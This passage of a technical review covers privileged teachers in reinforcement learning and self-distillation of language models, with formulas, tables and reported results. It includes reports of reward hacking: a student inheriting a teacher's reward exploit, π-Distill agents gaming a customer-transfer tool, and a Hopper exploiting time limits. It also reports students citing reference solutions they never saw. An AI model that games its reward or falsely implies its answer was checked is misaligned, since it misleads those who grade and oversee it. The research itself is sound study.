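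$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \max_a \sum_s b_t(s)\,\pi_T(a \mid s)\right]$$

A teacher trained with precise motors can use movements that suit only one exact posture. Motor noise keeps pushing a teacher into neighbouring postures, so the teacher learns actions that work across several of them, and a student with a blurred view of the posture can copy those actions. The advantage disappeared when the environment had no motor noise, probably because the student could then identify the state almost exactly. This remedy also wouldn't help with the two doors, where the hidden states require opposite actions. Song and colleagues did not study tasks in which the agent has to seek information.

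### Changing the teacher

Several remedies make the teacher easier to copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward wherever the student cannot match it:

$$r_t - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid h_t)\right)$$

They also adjust the teacher's network directly to bring its actions closer to the student's. In the two-door task, a teacher that opens the correct door while its student guesses diverges from the student by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so it earns $1 - 0.69\lambda$. A teacher that reads the sign earns 0.9, with no penalty once the student has learned to do the same. Reading is therefore better if $\lambda$ is above about 0.14. Too large a penalty early in training could keep the teacher from trying anything the student doesn't already do.

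In one task, a quadrotor drone had to avoid pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were, so it didn't need to point the camera at them. The penalized teacher learned to face the direction of flight, and its student succeeded in 46% of runs, compared with 8% with DAgger. Much of this gain came from having the teacher and student share the final layer of their networks. With that layer but no penalty or direct adjustment, the student succeeded in 38% of runs. In the paper's results table, success on a drawer-opening task is 88% for the full method, 61% without the alignment and 34% for DAgger. The advantage over DAgger is smaller in the paper's text, at 77% against 47%.

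Li and colleagues' method, Guided Policy Optimization, trains the teacher and student together. In each round, the teacher collects experience, reinforcement learning improves the teacher, the student copies it, and the program resets the teacher to the student's policy. The two-door task shows why this works. Suppose both begin by choosing left, right and reading with equal probability, and always obey the sign after reading it. When the prize is on the left, the three choices are worth 1, −1 and 0.9, which average 0.3, so their advantages are 0.7, −1.3 and 0.6. When the prize is on the right, the first two advantages swap. The student learns the average change across the two cases, which is −0.3 for each door and +0.6 for reading. If the teacher kept improving without the reset, it would soon stop reading the sign.

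Li and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, the student improves as if it were doing reinforcement learning itself. In practice, they keep the teacher within a set distance of the student instead of resetting it fully. On simulated bodies with noisy sensors and no velocity readings, two versions of the method generally came first and second. An asymmetric actor-critic came third, ahead of the methods that copied a separately trained teacher. On a hard memory task, both versions did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the student could not remember enough to follow the teacher and the permitted distance between them was too large.

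*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts what the teacher can use. Two encoders convert the teacher's and student's observations into a shared representation. Training the encoders pulls together representations of the same moment and pushes apart those of different moments, which tends to keep only the information both sides have. A single policy learns from the teacher's version of the representation and then runs on the student's. The reward never trains the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues tried training them on it, private information leaked back in, and success on one task fell from 100% to 28%.

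In that task, Corners, a goal is hidden in one of four corners, and only the teacher knows which one. The table compares the students' success rates on Corners and two other navigation tasks, and the total reward of a simulated runner that sees partly masked images.

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fixed recordings | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
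| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Reinforcement learning with an imitation term (COSIL) | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning on the student's inputs | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

Mammadov and colleagues chose these tasks to produce an imitation gap, so copying fails less often in general than it does in the table. When the students also had the teachers' information, they matched or came close to their teachers under all the older methods. A badly matched teacher can be worse than none, since reinforcement learning with no teacher beat every older method on three of the four tasks.

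RAIL closes the gap by removing the information that caused it from the teacher's representation. A simple network trained to predict the goal's corner from that representation was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The teacher therefore has to search the corners, as the student will. The teacher's remaining advantage is a compact description of what both can observe, which matters most when the student works from images.

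### Adding a reward for the student

The remaining remedies leave the teacher unchanged and give the student an incentive besides copying it. The most direct is reinforcement learning after copying, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists as an optional step in the standard recipe. In the two-door task, a student that has learned never to read the sign will not discover that reading it increases its reward unless the designer adds random exploration. The student also starts without a critic suited to its own policy, which *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), an earlier paper by Mammadov and colleagues, gives as a reason fine-tuning can fail.

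The closest measurement comes from Messikommer and colleagues, who tested a method that shifts gradually from copying to reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 31% of drone runs and 61% of drawer runs, compared with 8% and 34% for DAgger. Their own method improved on DAgger by more.

Sometimes the designer has demonstrations but no reward to train on. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) first infer a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Because the demonstrator never searches for information, the demonstrations don't show how much the reward penalises searching, so the designer supplies a prior belief about that penalty. The agent then computes the best policy given its uncertainty.

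Vuorio and colleagues' test resembles the two-door task, with rewards of 10 for finding gold, −100 for finding a tiger and −1 for listening at the doors. Ignoring discounting, a student that copies the demonstrator averages −45, while one that listens first earns 9 if listening is perfectly reliable. With noisy listening, their agent listened more when the prior made the penalty for listening small, and never stopped when the prior made listening as rewarding as gold. In the two-door task, the prior could be quite inaccurate and still work, since reading the sign beats guessing at any penalty below 1. The method requires the designer to know in advance where searching is safe, and they tested it only in small artificial environments.

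### Can a student inherit an exploit?

A teacher trained by reinforcement learning may learn to exploit flaws in the simulator's reward, and its student is trained to copy the resulting actions regardless of what they achieve. The behavior the student inherits should depend on whether the exploit requires privileged information. The following examples are inferences, because none of the experiments above tested a reward known to be flawed.

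Suppose again that the sensor behind the left door always reports a prize. A teacher that knows where the prize is can earn a written reward of 1 either by opening the correct door or by always opening the left one. The penalty in Student-Informed Teacher Training favours the second policy, an exploit, because a student can copy it perfectly. Guided Policy Optimization and RAIL would also favour it, since it needs no private information and earns more reward than reading the sign. The student would then show no imitation gap, despite a true reward of 0. In their earlier paper, Mammadov and colleagues warn that changing a teacher's reward can lead to reward hacking, but they do not test this.

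Other exploits depend on information the student lacks. For example, a simulator bug might give a reward of 1 for shaking the robot's arm when a hidden variable has a certain value, which happens in 30% of episodes. Shaking at any other time gives a penalty of 0.1. The teacher shakes the arm only when the bug rewards it, and gains 0.3 per episode on average. The student cannot see the variable, so it shakes the arm in a random 30% of episodes and gains $0.3 \times (0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 0.1)$, or about 0.07. On a real robot, which doesn't have the bug, the habit only wastes energy. An engineer who examined only the student might mistake this for clumsy imitation and miss that the teacher had gamed its reward, so the teacher's behaviour is worth checking before copying it.

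*Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) provides the closest experimental support. It tested a teacher whose goal was to earn as little reward as possible. Every student that cloned the teacher's actions failed, but a student that learned from the real reward, with the teacher's value estimates as an additional signal, still made progress. Reinforcement learning after copying could likewise correct an inherited exploit, but only if the reward is sound. Further training in the same faulty simulator would reward the exploit again.

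## What happens when a language model is taught by a copy that has seen the answer?

The reference answer to a mathematics problem is reward-relevant state, because the grader sets the reward by comparing the model's final answer with it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this comparison gives the model one number per attempt. On-policy self-distillation uses the same answer to give feedback on every token. A copy of the model is given the answer, usually with a worked solution, and the original model is trained to match the copy's predictions for each token. Models often improve under this training, but experiments in 2026 found that much of the improvement also appears when the copy is given no answer.

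### How the informed copy teaches

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the version that most later studies test. Each round has three steps:

1. The student reads the problem and writes a response, usually of at most 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem, the reference solution and the student's response. It writes nothing itself. At each position in the response, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
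3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own and adjusts the student to bring them closer.

This resembles DAgger, except that the teacher's label is a full set of probabilities and not a single action.

Let $x$ be the problem, $y^*$ the reference solution, $y$ the student's response and $y_{<n}$ the part of it before position $n$. For a candidate token $v$, the student's and teacher's probabilities are

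$$p_S(v) = \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<n}), \qquad p_T(v) = \pi_{\theta_0}(v \mid x, y^*, y_{<n})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's current parameters and $\theta_0$ for the original ones. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n}\sum_{v} \min\left(p_T(v)\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},\ \tau\right)\right]$$

The expectation is over responses sampled from the student. Without the cap $\tau$, the sum over $v$ is the KL divergence from teacher to student, which is largest where the teacher assigns a token high probability and the student assigns it low probability. The cap, usually 0.05, stops a few tokens from dominating the total. The outer sum averages over positions.

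Robert and Qader (2026) derive the resulting update in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method. If we ignore the cap, training changes the student's score for each token $v$ in proportion to $p_T(v) - p_S(v)$. Suppose the student has just finished a correct calculation and gives the word "wait" a probability of 0.30, while the teacher, which has seen the answer, gives it 0.05. The update lowers the student's score for "wait" in proportion to the difference, 0.25.

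The formula contains no reward, so a student trained this way cannot discover an exploit by trial and error, but it could still copy one from its teacher.

Self-distillation can also take little compute. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, over 50 training steps on the same mathematics problems. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, self-distillation took 0.66 GPU-hours and raised average accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours and raised it to 37.1%. The 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell under both methods, from 64.1% to 60.8% with self-distillation and to 63.4% with GRPO.

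### Learning from what the informed copy writes

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher only gives feedback on the student's attempts, which may not help much if the student never gets close to a solution. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) proposes π-Distill, in which the informed teacher writes the attempts instead.

The method is designed for tasks such as customer service, in which an agent looks up orders and changes bookings over many steps. Small models rarely complete these tasks, so they get few rewards to learn from. Stronger models do complete them, but their developers often reveal only the models' actions, not their reasoning. The teacher is therefore given information about a stronger model's successful actions in one of three forms: the full tool calls, the names of the tools alone, or a hint that the model being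 trained has written from a record of those actions.

One set of parameters plays both roles. With the record in its input, $I$, the model is the teacher $\pi_T(o \mid s, I)$, and without it the model is the student $\pi_S(o \mid s)$. Here $s$ is the interaction so far and $o$ is what the model writes. Training maximizes a weighted sum, $\alpha J_T + (1-\alpha) J_S$, where

$$J_T = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_T}\left[R(o,s)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

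$$J_S = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi_S(o \mid s)}{\pi_T(o \mid s, I)}\, R(o,s)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

The first line trains the teacher to earn reward while staying close to what the student might write, much like the penalty in Student-Informed Teacher Training. The second line trains the student on the teacher's attempts, using a ratio to correct for the teacher having written them. The KL term in each line updates only the role being trained.

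π-Distill beat the usual method of imitation followed by reinforcement learning on two benchmarks, a travel-planning task and a simulated shop, even though that method had access to the stronger model's full reasoning.

Because π-Distill uses a reward, it can also reinforce behaviour that exploits flaws in that reward. Penaloza and colleagues had to remove a tool that transferred customers to human staff, because it consistently led to reward hacking. They also changed the travel-planning reward because the original version, which checked easy requirements before hard ones, led models into undesired behaviour. They do not report whether the privileged records affected either problem.

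### How much of the gain comes from the answer?

A student may improve on the original model without learning anything from the reference solution, because the teacher often differs from the student in more than access to that solution. Qwen3 models can write out long reasoning before answering (thinking mode) or answer at once (direct mode), and many experiments pair a teacher in thinking mode with a student in direct mode. The student might then improve by picking up habits that the model already had in thinking mode.

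*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,319 mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers prepared six contexts for the teacher, ranging from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to a complete reasoning trace (4,916 tokens). All six ended with the same answer, so they differed only in how much they explained. Other student models learned from a teacher with either no reference or the answer to a different problem.

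Li and colleagues kept the teacher and student in the same mode and compared the effects of showing the teacher a full solution, the answer alone, or a solution to an unrelated problem. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the solution with short hints that did not include the answer, such as a useful method's name or the problem's category. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the model before training.

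| Extra context for the teacher | Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Li and colleagues, average of five models | Tian and colleagues, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.8 | – | – |
| Another problem's answer or solution | +1.7 | −0.7 | – |
| Correct answer only | +2.4 | −3.7 | +4.6 |
| Category of the problem | – | – | +5.1 |
| Name of a method | – | – | +6.1 |
| Worked solution | +3.1 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
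| Complete reasoning trace | +2.4 | – | – |

The columns are not comparable with each other because the models, modes and tests differ. Tian and colleagues also report the best checkpoint for each test, which inflates all their gains. Li and colleagues' figures are for student responses of up to 256 tokens.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a teacher with no reference produced a gain of 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 points for the best context. The 1.3-point difference had a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.4 and was no longer significant after a correction for testing six contexts. Li and colleagues found a similar split when they paired direct students with thinking teachers. Average accuracy in thinking mode rose from 53.5% to 56.2% with the full solution and to 55.4% without it, so about 70% of the gain occurred without the solution.

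The largest gains have the same explanation. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B in direct mode and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Its average score rose from 35.6% to 59.4% with a thinking teacher that had the correct solution, and to 60.3% with a thinking teacher that had no solution. When the teacher was also in direct mode, the student scored 59.5% if the teacher had the correct solution and 67.6% if it had a solution to a different problem. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a solution to a different problem cannot have taught the student how to solve the problem it was given. It may have prompted the teacher to favour longer, more careful working.

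Showing the teacher a wrong answer can work just as well as showing it the correct one. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on problems with whole-number answers, using teachers that saw only a final answer. Test accuracy was 39.9% with correct answers, and 42.2% and 40.8% with two kinds of wrong answer. Training OLMo-3-7B-Think this way lowered its accuracy, whether the answers were right or wrong.

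The content of the reference matters in some cases. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a worked solution with one of similar length from another problem, accuracy fell by about two points. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, accuracy at step 50 was two points higher with the complete trace than without a reference. By step 100 both students were less accurate than the original model, though the one whose teacher saw the trace had lost less. Shrestha and Tessier found that the reference helped their two smaller models on competition mathematics but hurt the smallest one on science.

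In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models did better when the teacher saw a hint instead of the full solution, and three training runs for two of the hints supported this. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the category hint beat the full solution by an average of 0.96 points. But their main comparison doesn't include a student whose teacher saw neither a hint nor the solution. A category such as "number theory" gives a capable teacher very little information, so the hints may have done better mainly because they interfered less.

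### Less checking

A model that reasons at length needs to notice its mistakes and try other approaches. A teacher that already knows the answer doesn't need to, just as the teacher in the two-door task didn't need to read the sign. Training on this teacher's probabilities therefore discourages words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student may learn to stop checking for mistakes.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, call this fork suppression, because it removes points where the reasoning could change direction. The damage was greatest when students wrote long responses during training. Robert and Qader report that the largest loss among five thinking models was 17% of the original accuracy. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the number of exploratory words per 1,000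 tokens fell sharply, along with accuracy, when Qwen3-1.7B trained in thinking mode.

Checking and accuracy decline together, but this does not establish that less checking makes students less accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that informed teachers discouraged these words in both short direct responses and long thinking ones, but training on the short responses raised accuracy while training on the long ones lowered it. When they removed the training signal at these words in the short responses, students used the words about as often as before and were no more accurate. Li and colleagues' thinking students also wrote 18% longer responses after training, but their accuracy fell by 2.8 points, so the problem is not simply that students stop reasoning too soon.

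*Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger intervention, which had more effect. The intervention changed the teacher's internal activations while it computed its probabilities, which made it favour reconsidering. Students of this teacher reconsidered about as often as the original model and were more accurate than students of an unmodified teacher. The intervention also stopped the teacher from mentioning the reference solution, so either change could explain the accuracy gain.

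Average accuracy can also rise while a model's solutions become less varied. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's chance of solving a problem on one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve and lost some of its rarer solutions.

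### Targets the student cannot reach

A teacher with the full solution can favour a correct step that the student's response does not yet support. For example, it may predict the final answer before the student has derived it. The student can match that prediction only by guessing or by skipping the derivation.

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, measured how much probability teachers assigned to tokens to which their students assigned little probability. In responses longer than 1,024 tokens, this share rose substantially over the last 40% of the response. By then, the student's working had probably diverged from the reference solution, which the teacher still had in its input.

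The paper's remedy uses two teachers. One sees the first half of the solution, and the other sees all of it. The student's target is

$$\ln q_\lambda(v) = \ln q_{\text{half}}(v) + \lambda\left[\ln q_{\text{full}}(v) - \ln q_{\text{half}}(v)\right] - C$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the first teacher's view, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the second's. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and one of them leads straight to the answer. If the first teacher gives this token a probability of 0.10 and the second gives it 0.40, then $\lambda = 0.6$ sets the target at about 0.25. Compared with copying the fully informed teacher, this method reduced unsupported shortcuts by 21.7% and raised average scores by 2.3 points.

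Students can also learn to cite a solution they have never seen. In an example from Zhang, a trained model given only the problem refers to a "reference solution". Chen and colleagues call these reference hallucinations. The teacher's input contains a reference, so phrases that mention one are likely under the teacher, and the student learns to produce them. A person or model grading the response might take such a phrase as evidence that someone had checked the answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the modified teacher brought the rate of these references back to that of the original model.

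π-Distill has some built-in protection against this problem. If the teacher writes "as the earlier record shows", and the student would find that phrase very unlikely, the KL penalty reduces the teacher's objective. The protection is only partial, because a teacher that earns enough extra reward can afford the penalty, and both roles share the same parameters.

### Traces of the training answers

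Some trace of the reference answer reaches the student even when the answer is kept out of its input. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, tested whether an attacker could tell which problems and answers a developer had used for training. This matters if, for example, the teacher's references are confidential medical notes.

The attacker already has a candidate problem and its answer, and asks the student for several new responses. For each token $y_t$ in a response, the attacker compares the student's probability with those of $K$ similar models trained without that candidate:

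$$d_t = \ln p_{\text{student}}(y_t) - \max_{k \le K} \ln p_k(y_t)$$

A positive $d_t$ means the student assigned the token a higher probability than any comparison model did. The attack averages these values, giving less weight to the negative ones, and a high average suggests the candidate was in the training set.

Lu and colleagues tested 15 student models in mathematics, medicine and programming, each with 512 records from its training set and 512 from outside it. Given one record of each kind, the attack ranked the training record higher 87.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler attack, which uses the probability the student assigns to the reference answer, did so only 51.6% of the time on one of the mathematics models. A developer who ran only the simpler attack would wrongly conclude that this model had retained nothing.

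The attack does not show that a student can recite its training answers, since the attacker must supply both the problem and the answer. It also cannot separate the effect of seeing the answer from that of practising on the problem, because the comparison models had seen neither. Most of the students were taught by a separate model rather than a copy of themselves. Lu and colleagues tested self-distillation on one mathematics model. The attack was less accurate on that model at every checkpoint, but its accuracy improved as training went on.

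Protecting against the attack reduces the benefit of training. For one mathematics student, full training raised test accuracy by 5.0 points and left the attack 91.6% accurate on the same measure. Training only a small set of added parameters reduced the gain to 2.5 points and the attack's accuracy to 64.6%. Also limiting each record's influence and adding noise reduced the gain to 1.7 points and the attack's accuracy to chance.

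### Which context helps?

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information helps if the student can work it out for itself once it no longer has a teacher, which fits the robotics results. They use this rule to rank types of privileged information by risk. The final answer is the riskiest, because reaching it requires the whole solution. Next come worked solutions, then reasoning traces, plans, grading criteria and feedback on specific errors. They acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this ranking.

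Li and colleagues' results support the top of the ranking, since the answer alone did more harm than a full solution or an unrelated one. Robert and Qader cite another comparison, in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. Students scored 59.5% when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0% when it saw nothing extra, and 71.3% when it saw hints about the steps.

Other results contradict it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the bare answer did no harm and worked about as well as the complete trace. Tian and colleagues found that the bare answer worked as well as the full solution for their two larger models, but for their smallest model the full solution beat every hint. Robert and Qader themselves report that Kaur and colleagues' students stayed close to their original accuracy when the teacher saw only the answer, and that full solutions caused the large losses on long responses. In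 Li and colleagues' experiment, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, an unrelated solution lowered accuracy by 1.0 points, the same as the correct solution, even though an unrelated solution presupposes nothing about the problem.

How much the context changes the teacher's predictions is no better a guide. Li and colleagues found that the answer alone did the most harm even though it changed the teacher least, with an average KL divergence of 0.016, compared with 0.054 for an unrelated solution and 0.108 for the full solution. Tian and colleagues likewise found that this measure did not predict which context would produce the best student.

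The student's responses can matter more than what the teacher is shown. Zhang and colleagues kept the teacher and the references the same but had students write long thinking responses instead of short direct ones. Training then hurt the students' performance instead of improving it, whether the teacher saw the bare answer, the worked solution or the complete trace.

Feedback on specific errors, which is at the safe end of the ranking, has more consistent support. Robert and Qader describe a study in which the teacher saw a critique that repeated the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students taught this way scored 5.27 points higher than students whose teacher saw the reference solution. The solution changed the teacher's predictions throughout the response, including where the student was right, whereas the critique changed them only at the mistakes. This suggests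 judging a context by where it changes the teacher's predictions, as well as by how much of the solution it reveals. The study compared only two kinds of teacher context, and the critiques came from a separate model, which may have contributed knowledge that the student's own copy lacked.

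## What happens when the agent's own observations include the reward or its components?

An agent that receives reward-relevant state as an input can act on it directly, whereas a critic or a teacher affects the agent only through training. Designers often have good reason to provide this state, because an agent cannot do some tasks well without it. It can also reach an agent or its training program by accident, through a score on the screen or the timing of an episode's end, and this can make a learning method look better than it is.

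### When the agent needs to know

Suppose a robot works in a corridor of five squares, with a coffee machine at the left end and an office at the right end. Delivering coffee to the office earns a reward of 1, and each move subtracts 0.1. The robot starts in the middle square and observes only its position. If it already has the coffee, it should go right, which earns 0.8 after two moves. If it doesn't, it should go left first, and the whole trip of six moves earns 0.4. If too few steps remain to finish, it should stay put. The best action therefore depends on whether the robot has the coffee and how many steps remain, but the robot observes neither.

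*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar delivery task to introduce a way of tracking subgoals. A reward machine is a small program with a finite set of states. In the coffee task, it starts in state $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the robot reaches the coffee machine. Arriving at the office earns a reward of 1 in $u_1$ and nothing in $u_0$. The policy receives the machine's state alongside the environment's, so it is written $\pi(a \mid s, u)$. Without $u$, the reward depends on the robot's history, but with $u$ it depends only on $s$, $u$ and the robot's next move. An agent with a good memory could work out $u$ for itself, but supplying it means the agent doesn't have to learn how. The method covers only tasks that can be tracked with a finite number of stages, so it can't handle a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to a square.

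Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly add the number of remaining steps to the agent's input. Without it, the agent can't distinguish situations that differ only in the time left, and training averages their conflicting outcomes. In one grid task with three-step episodes, an agent without this input always headed for the nearest goal, losing 1 point per move, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent with the input stayed put in those cases. Adding the remaining time also improved scores and stability on many simulated robot tasks.

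An agent that observes a clock can also learn to exploit the time limit. Pardo and colleagues' one-legged Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining a little distance and then falling over. This is a good strategy if the task really ends then, but a flaw if the limit exists only to restart the simulator. For tasks of the second kind, Pardo and colleagues leave the clock out of the observations and, during training, add the estimated value of continuing past the cut-off. A Hopper trained this way in 200-step episodes could keep hopping for at least a million steps.

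The third case is a reward whose weights change. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers rewards that combine several measurable components, such as speed and energy use, according to a setting $\psi$. With two components and a weighted sum, for example, the reward is

$$r = \psi_1 c_1 + \psi_2 c_2$$

A robot cannot tell from its surroundings whether its user currently cares more about speed or saving energy, so the policy receives the reward parameters $\psi$ as an input. The agent collects experience under its main objective $\psi^*$, and the training program stores the reward components of each step. The program can then recompute the reward under other values of $\psi$ and train the agent on the same steps again. This improved performance on the main objective in several settings, and it lets users steer the trained agent by changing $\psi$.

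### Inferring the task from the last reward

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Suppose the two-door task has no sign, but the prize stays behind the same door for ten episodes in a row. The agent's first guess earns 0 on average. If it then sees which door it opened and what reward it received, it knows where the prize is and can earn 1 in each of the remaining nine episodes. An agent that never sees its reward earns 0 on average in every episode.

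Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the reward only to adjust the policy's parameters. Here the parameters stay the same for all ten episodes, so the reward can influence the agent's choices only as an input. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) give a recurrent network the current state, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network's memory carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when the task changes. Training maximizes the total reward over all the episodes of a task. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this gives the agent an implicit reason to explore early, because what it learns helps it get more reward in later episodes. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) also feeds the last reward and action to a recurrent network.

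Duan and colleagues tested the method on sets of slot machines with unknown odds. With ten machines and 100 pulls, choosing at random won 49.9 times on average, a strong hand-designed strategy (the Gittins index) won 82.8 times, and the trained network won 83.5 times. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times and the Gittins strategy won 463.7 times. When they trained the same network to copy the Gittins strategy, it performed as well as the strategy, so the shortfall came from the training algorithm, not the network or its inputs.

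### Past rewards, components, rules and targets

Several inputs go by names like "reward-conditioned", although they give the agent different information. The table shows four of them for the coffee robot.

| Input | Example | What the agent can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Past reward | −0.1 | How well the last action turned out |
| Components of the reward | Delivery 0, movement −0.1 | Which part of the reward changed |
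| The reward function | "A delivery earns 1 and each move costs 0.1" | What would earn reward in any situation |
| A target return | "Earn 0.4 from here" | How much reward it should aim for |

Past rewards and their components are measurements, so they can reveal something about the hidden state. The reward function is a rule, and knowing it doesn't tell the robot whether it is carrying coffee. Knowing the rule can still speed up learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues let the training program read the whole reward machine, so after each real step the program can also compute what the reward would have been at every other stage of the task. A step taken without coffee then also trains the robot for the return trip. The weights $\psi$ belong in this row too, since they complete the rule.

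A target return is an instruction about how much reward to obtain. The best-known method that uses one, the Decision Transformer, learns from recorded episodes to predict which action was taken, given the situation and the amount of reward still to come. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the user then chooses a target $R^*$, the agent takes the predicted action, and the program reduces the target by the reward received and repeats.

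The original two-door task, with its sign, shows how this works and how it fails. Suppose the recordings include some agents that guessed and others that read the sign and obeyed it. If the user asks for 0.9, the agent reads the sign, as the agents that earned 0.9 did. Reading the sign reduces the reward by 0.1, so the remaining target rises to 1, and the agent opens the door the sign shows. If the user asks for 1 at the start, the only matching recordings are lucky guesses, so the agent guesses too and earns 0 on average. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes this known weakness of high targets as a tendency to "count on luck". If the user asked for 5, which no recording achieved, training would not determine what the agent does.

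### A policy that sees only rewards and actions

Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, take the use of past rewards to its limit. Their policy receives no images, positions or other sensor readings. Its only input is the recent history

$$o_t = \big((r_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}), \dots, (r_t, a_t)\big)$$

The aim was a policy that would keep working when a robot's camera or a game's graphics changed. If the task, controls and reward stay the same, a policy with this input has nothing to relearn.

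A single reward says little about where the agent is, but a series of them can say a great deal. Suppose a point on a plane earns a reward equal to minus its distance from a goal at the origin. A reward of −5 places it somewhere on a circle of radius 5. If it is at $(x, y)$ and moves one unit to the right, its squared distance from the goal changes by

$$\left[(x+1)^2 + y^2\right] - \left[x^2 + y^2\right] = 2x + 1$$

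If the new reward is about −5.66, the squared distance has risen from 25 to 32, so $x$ was 3. Moving up one unit then raises it to 41. This increase of 9 equals $2y + 1$, so $y$ was 4. After two moves the agent knows its position exactly and can head for the goal, but both moves took it further away. An agent that could see its position would have headed for the goal from the start.

Byrd and colleagues give this idea a more general basis in Takens' theorem. Under suitable smoothness conditions, a history of $2D+1$ readings of a single number is in principle enough to reconstruct a state with $D$ dimensions. They also bound the loss in value compared with a policy that observes the environment normally:

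$$V^*(s_t) - V^*_{\text{reward}}(h_t) \le \frac{L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in reconstructing the state from the reward history, and $L$ measures how sharply the value can change between neighbouring states. The error must stay within $\varepsilon$ after every history, including at the first step, when the agent has seen at most one reward, so the bound is likely to be loose in practice.

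The policy is a recurrent network, so nobody has to choose the history length in advance. Reinforcement learning alone struggled because an agent that sees so little explores badly. Byrd and colleagues added a penalty, $(a_t - a_t^*)^2$, for departing from the actions $a_t^*$ of an expert with normal observations. The expert is a privileged teacher, but the reinforcement learning term still rewards exploratory actions that increase return, which should limit the imitation gap. The expert helped most in a car-racing game, where leaving the track ends the episode and cuts off the reward signal.

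In Pointmass (steering a point to a target), the trained policies reached 95% of the score of a policy that sees the state. They reached 66% in Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and 70% in the racing game. The Cartpole gap may be smaller, since in a later comparison in the same paper the trained policy scored 836 and the policy that sees the state scored 915, a ratio of 91%.

Performance fell as the number of dimensions grew. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward in versions of Pointmass.

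| Dimensions | Policy that sees the state | Policy that sees rewards and actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 86.0% |
| 6 | 99.1% | 57.2% |

Byrd and colleagues attribute the drop to reconstruction error, which they expect to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if the history length is fixed. They do not prove this. In the noise-free example above, each extra dimension requires only one extra move, so part of the drop may come from the difficulty of learning to probe systematically.

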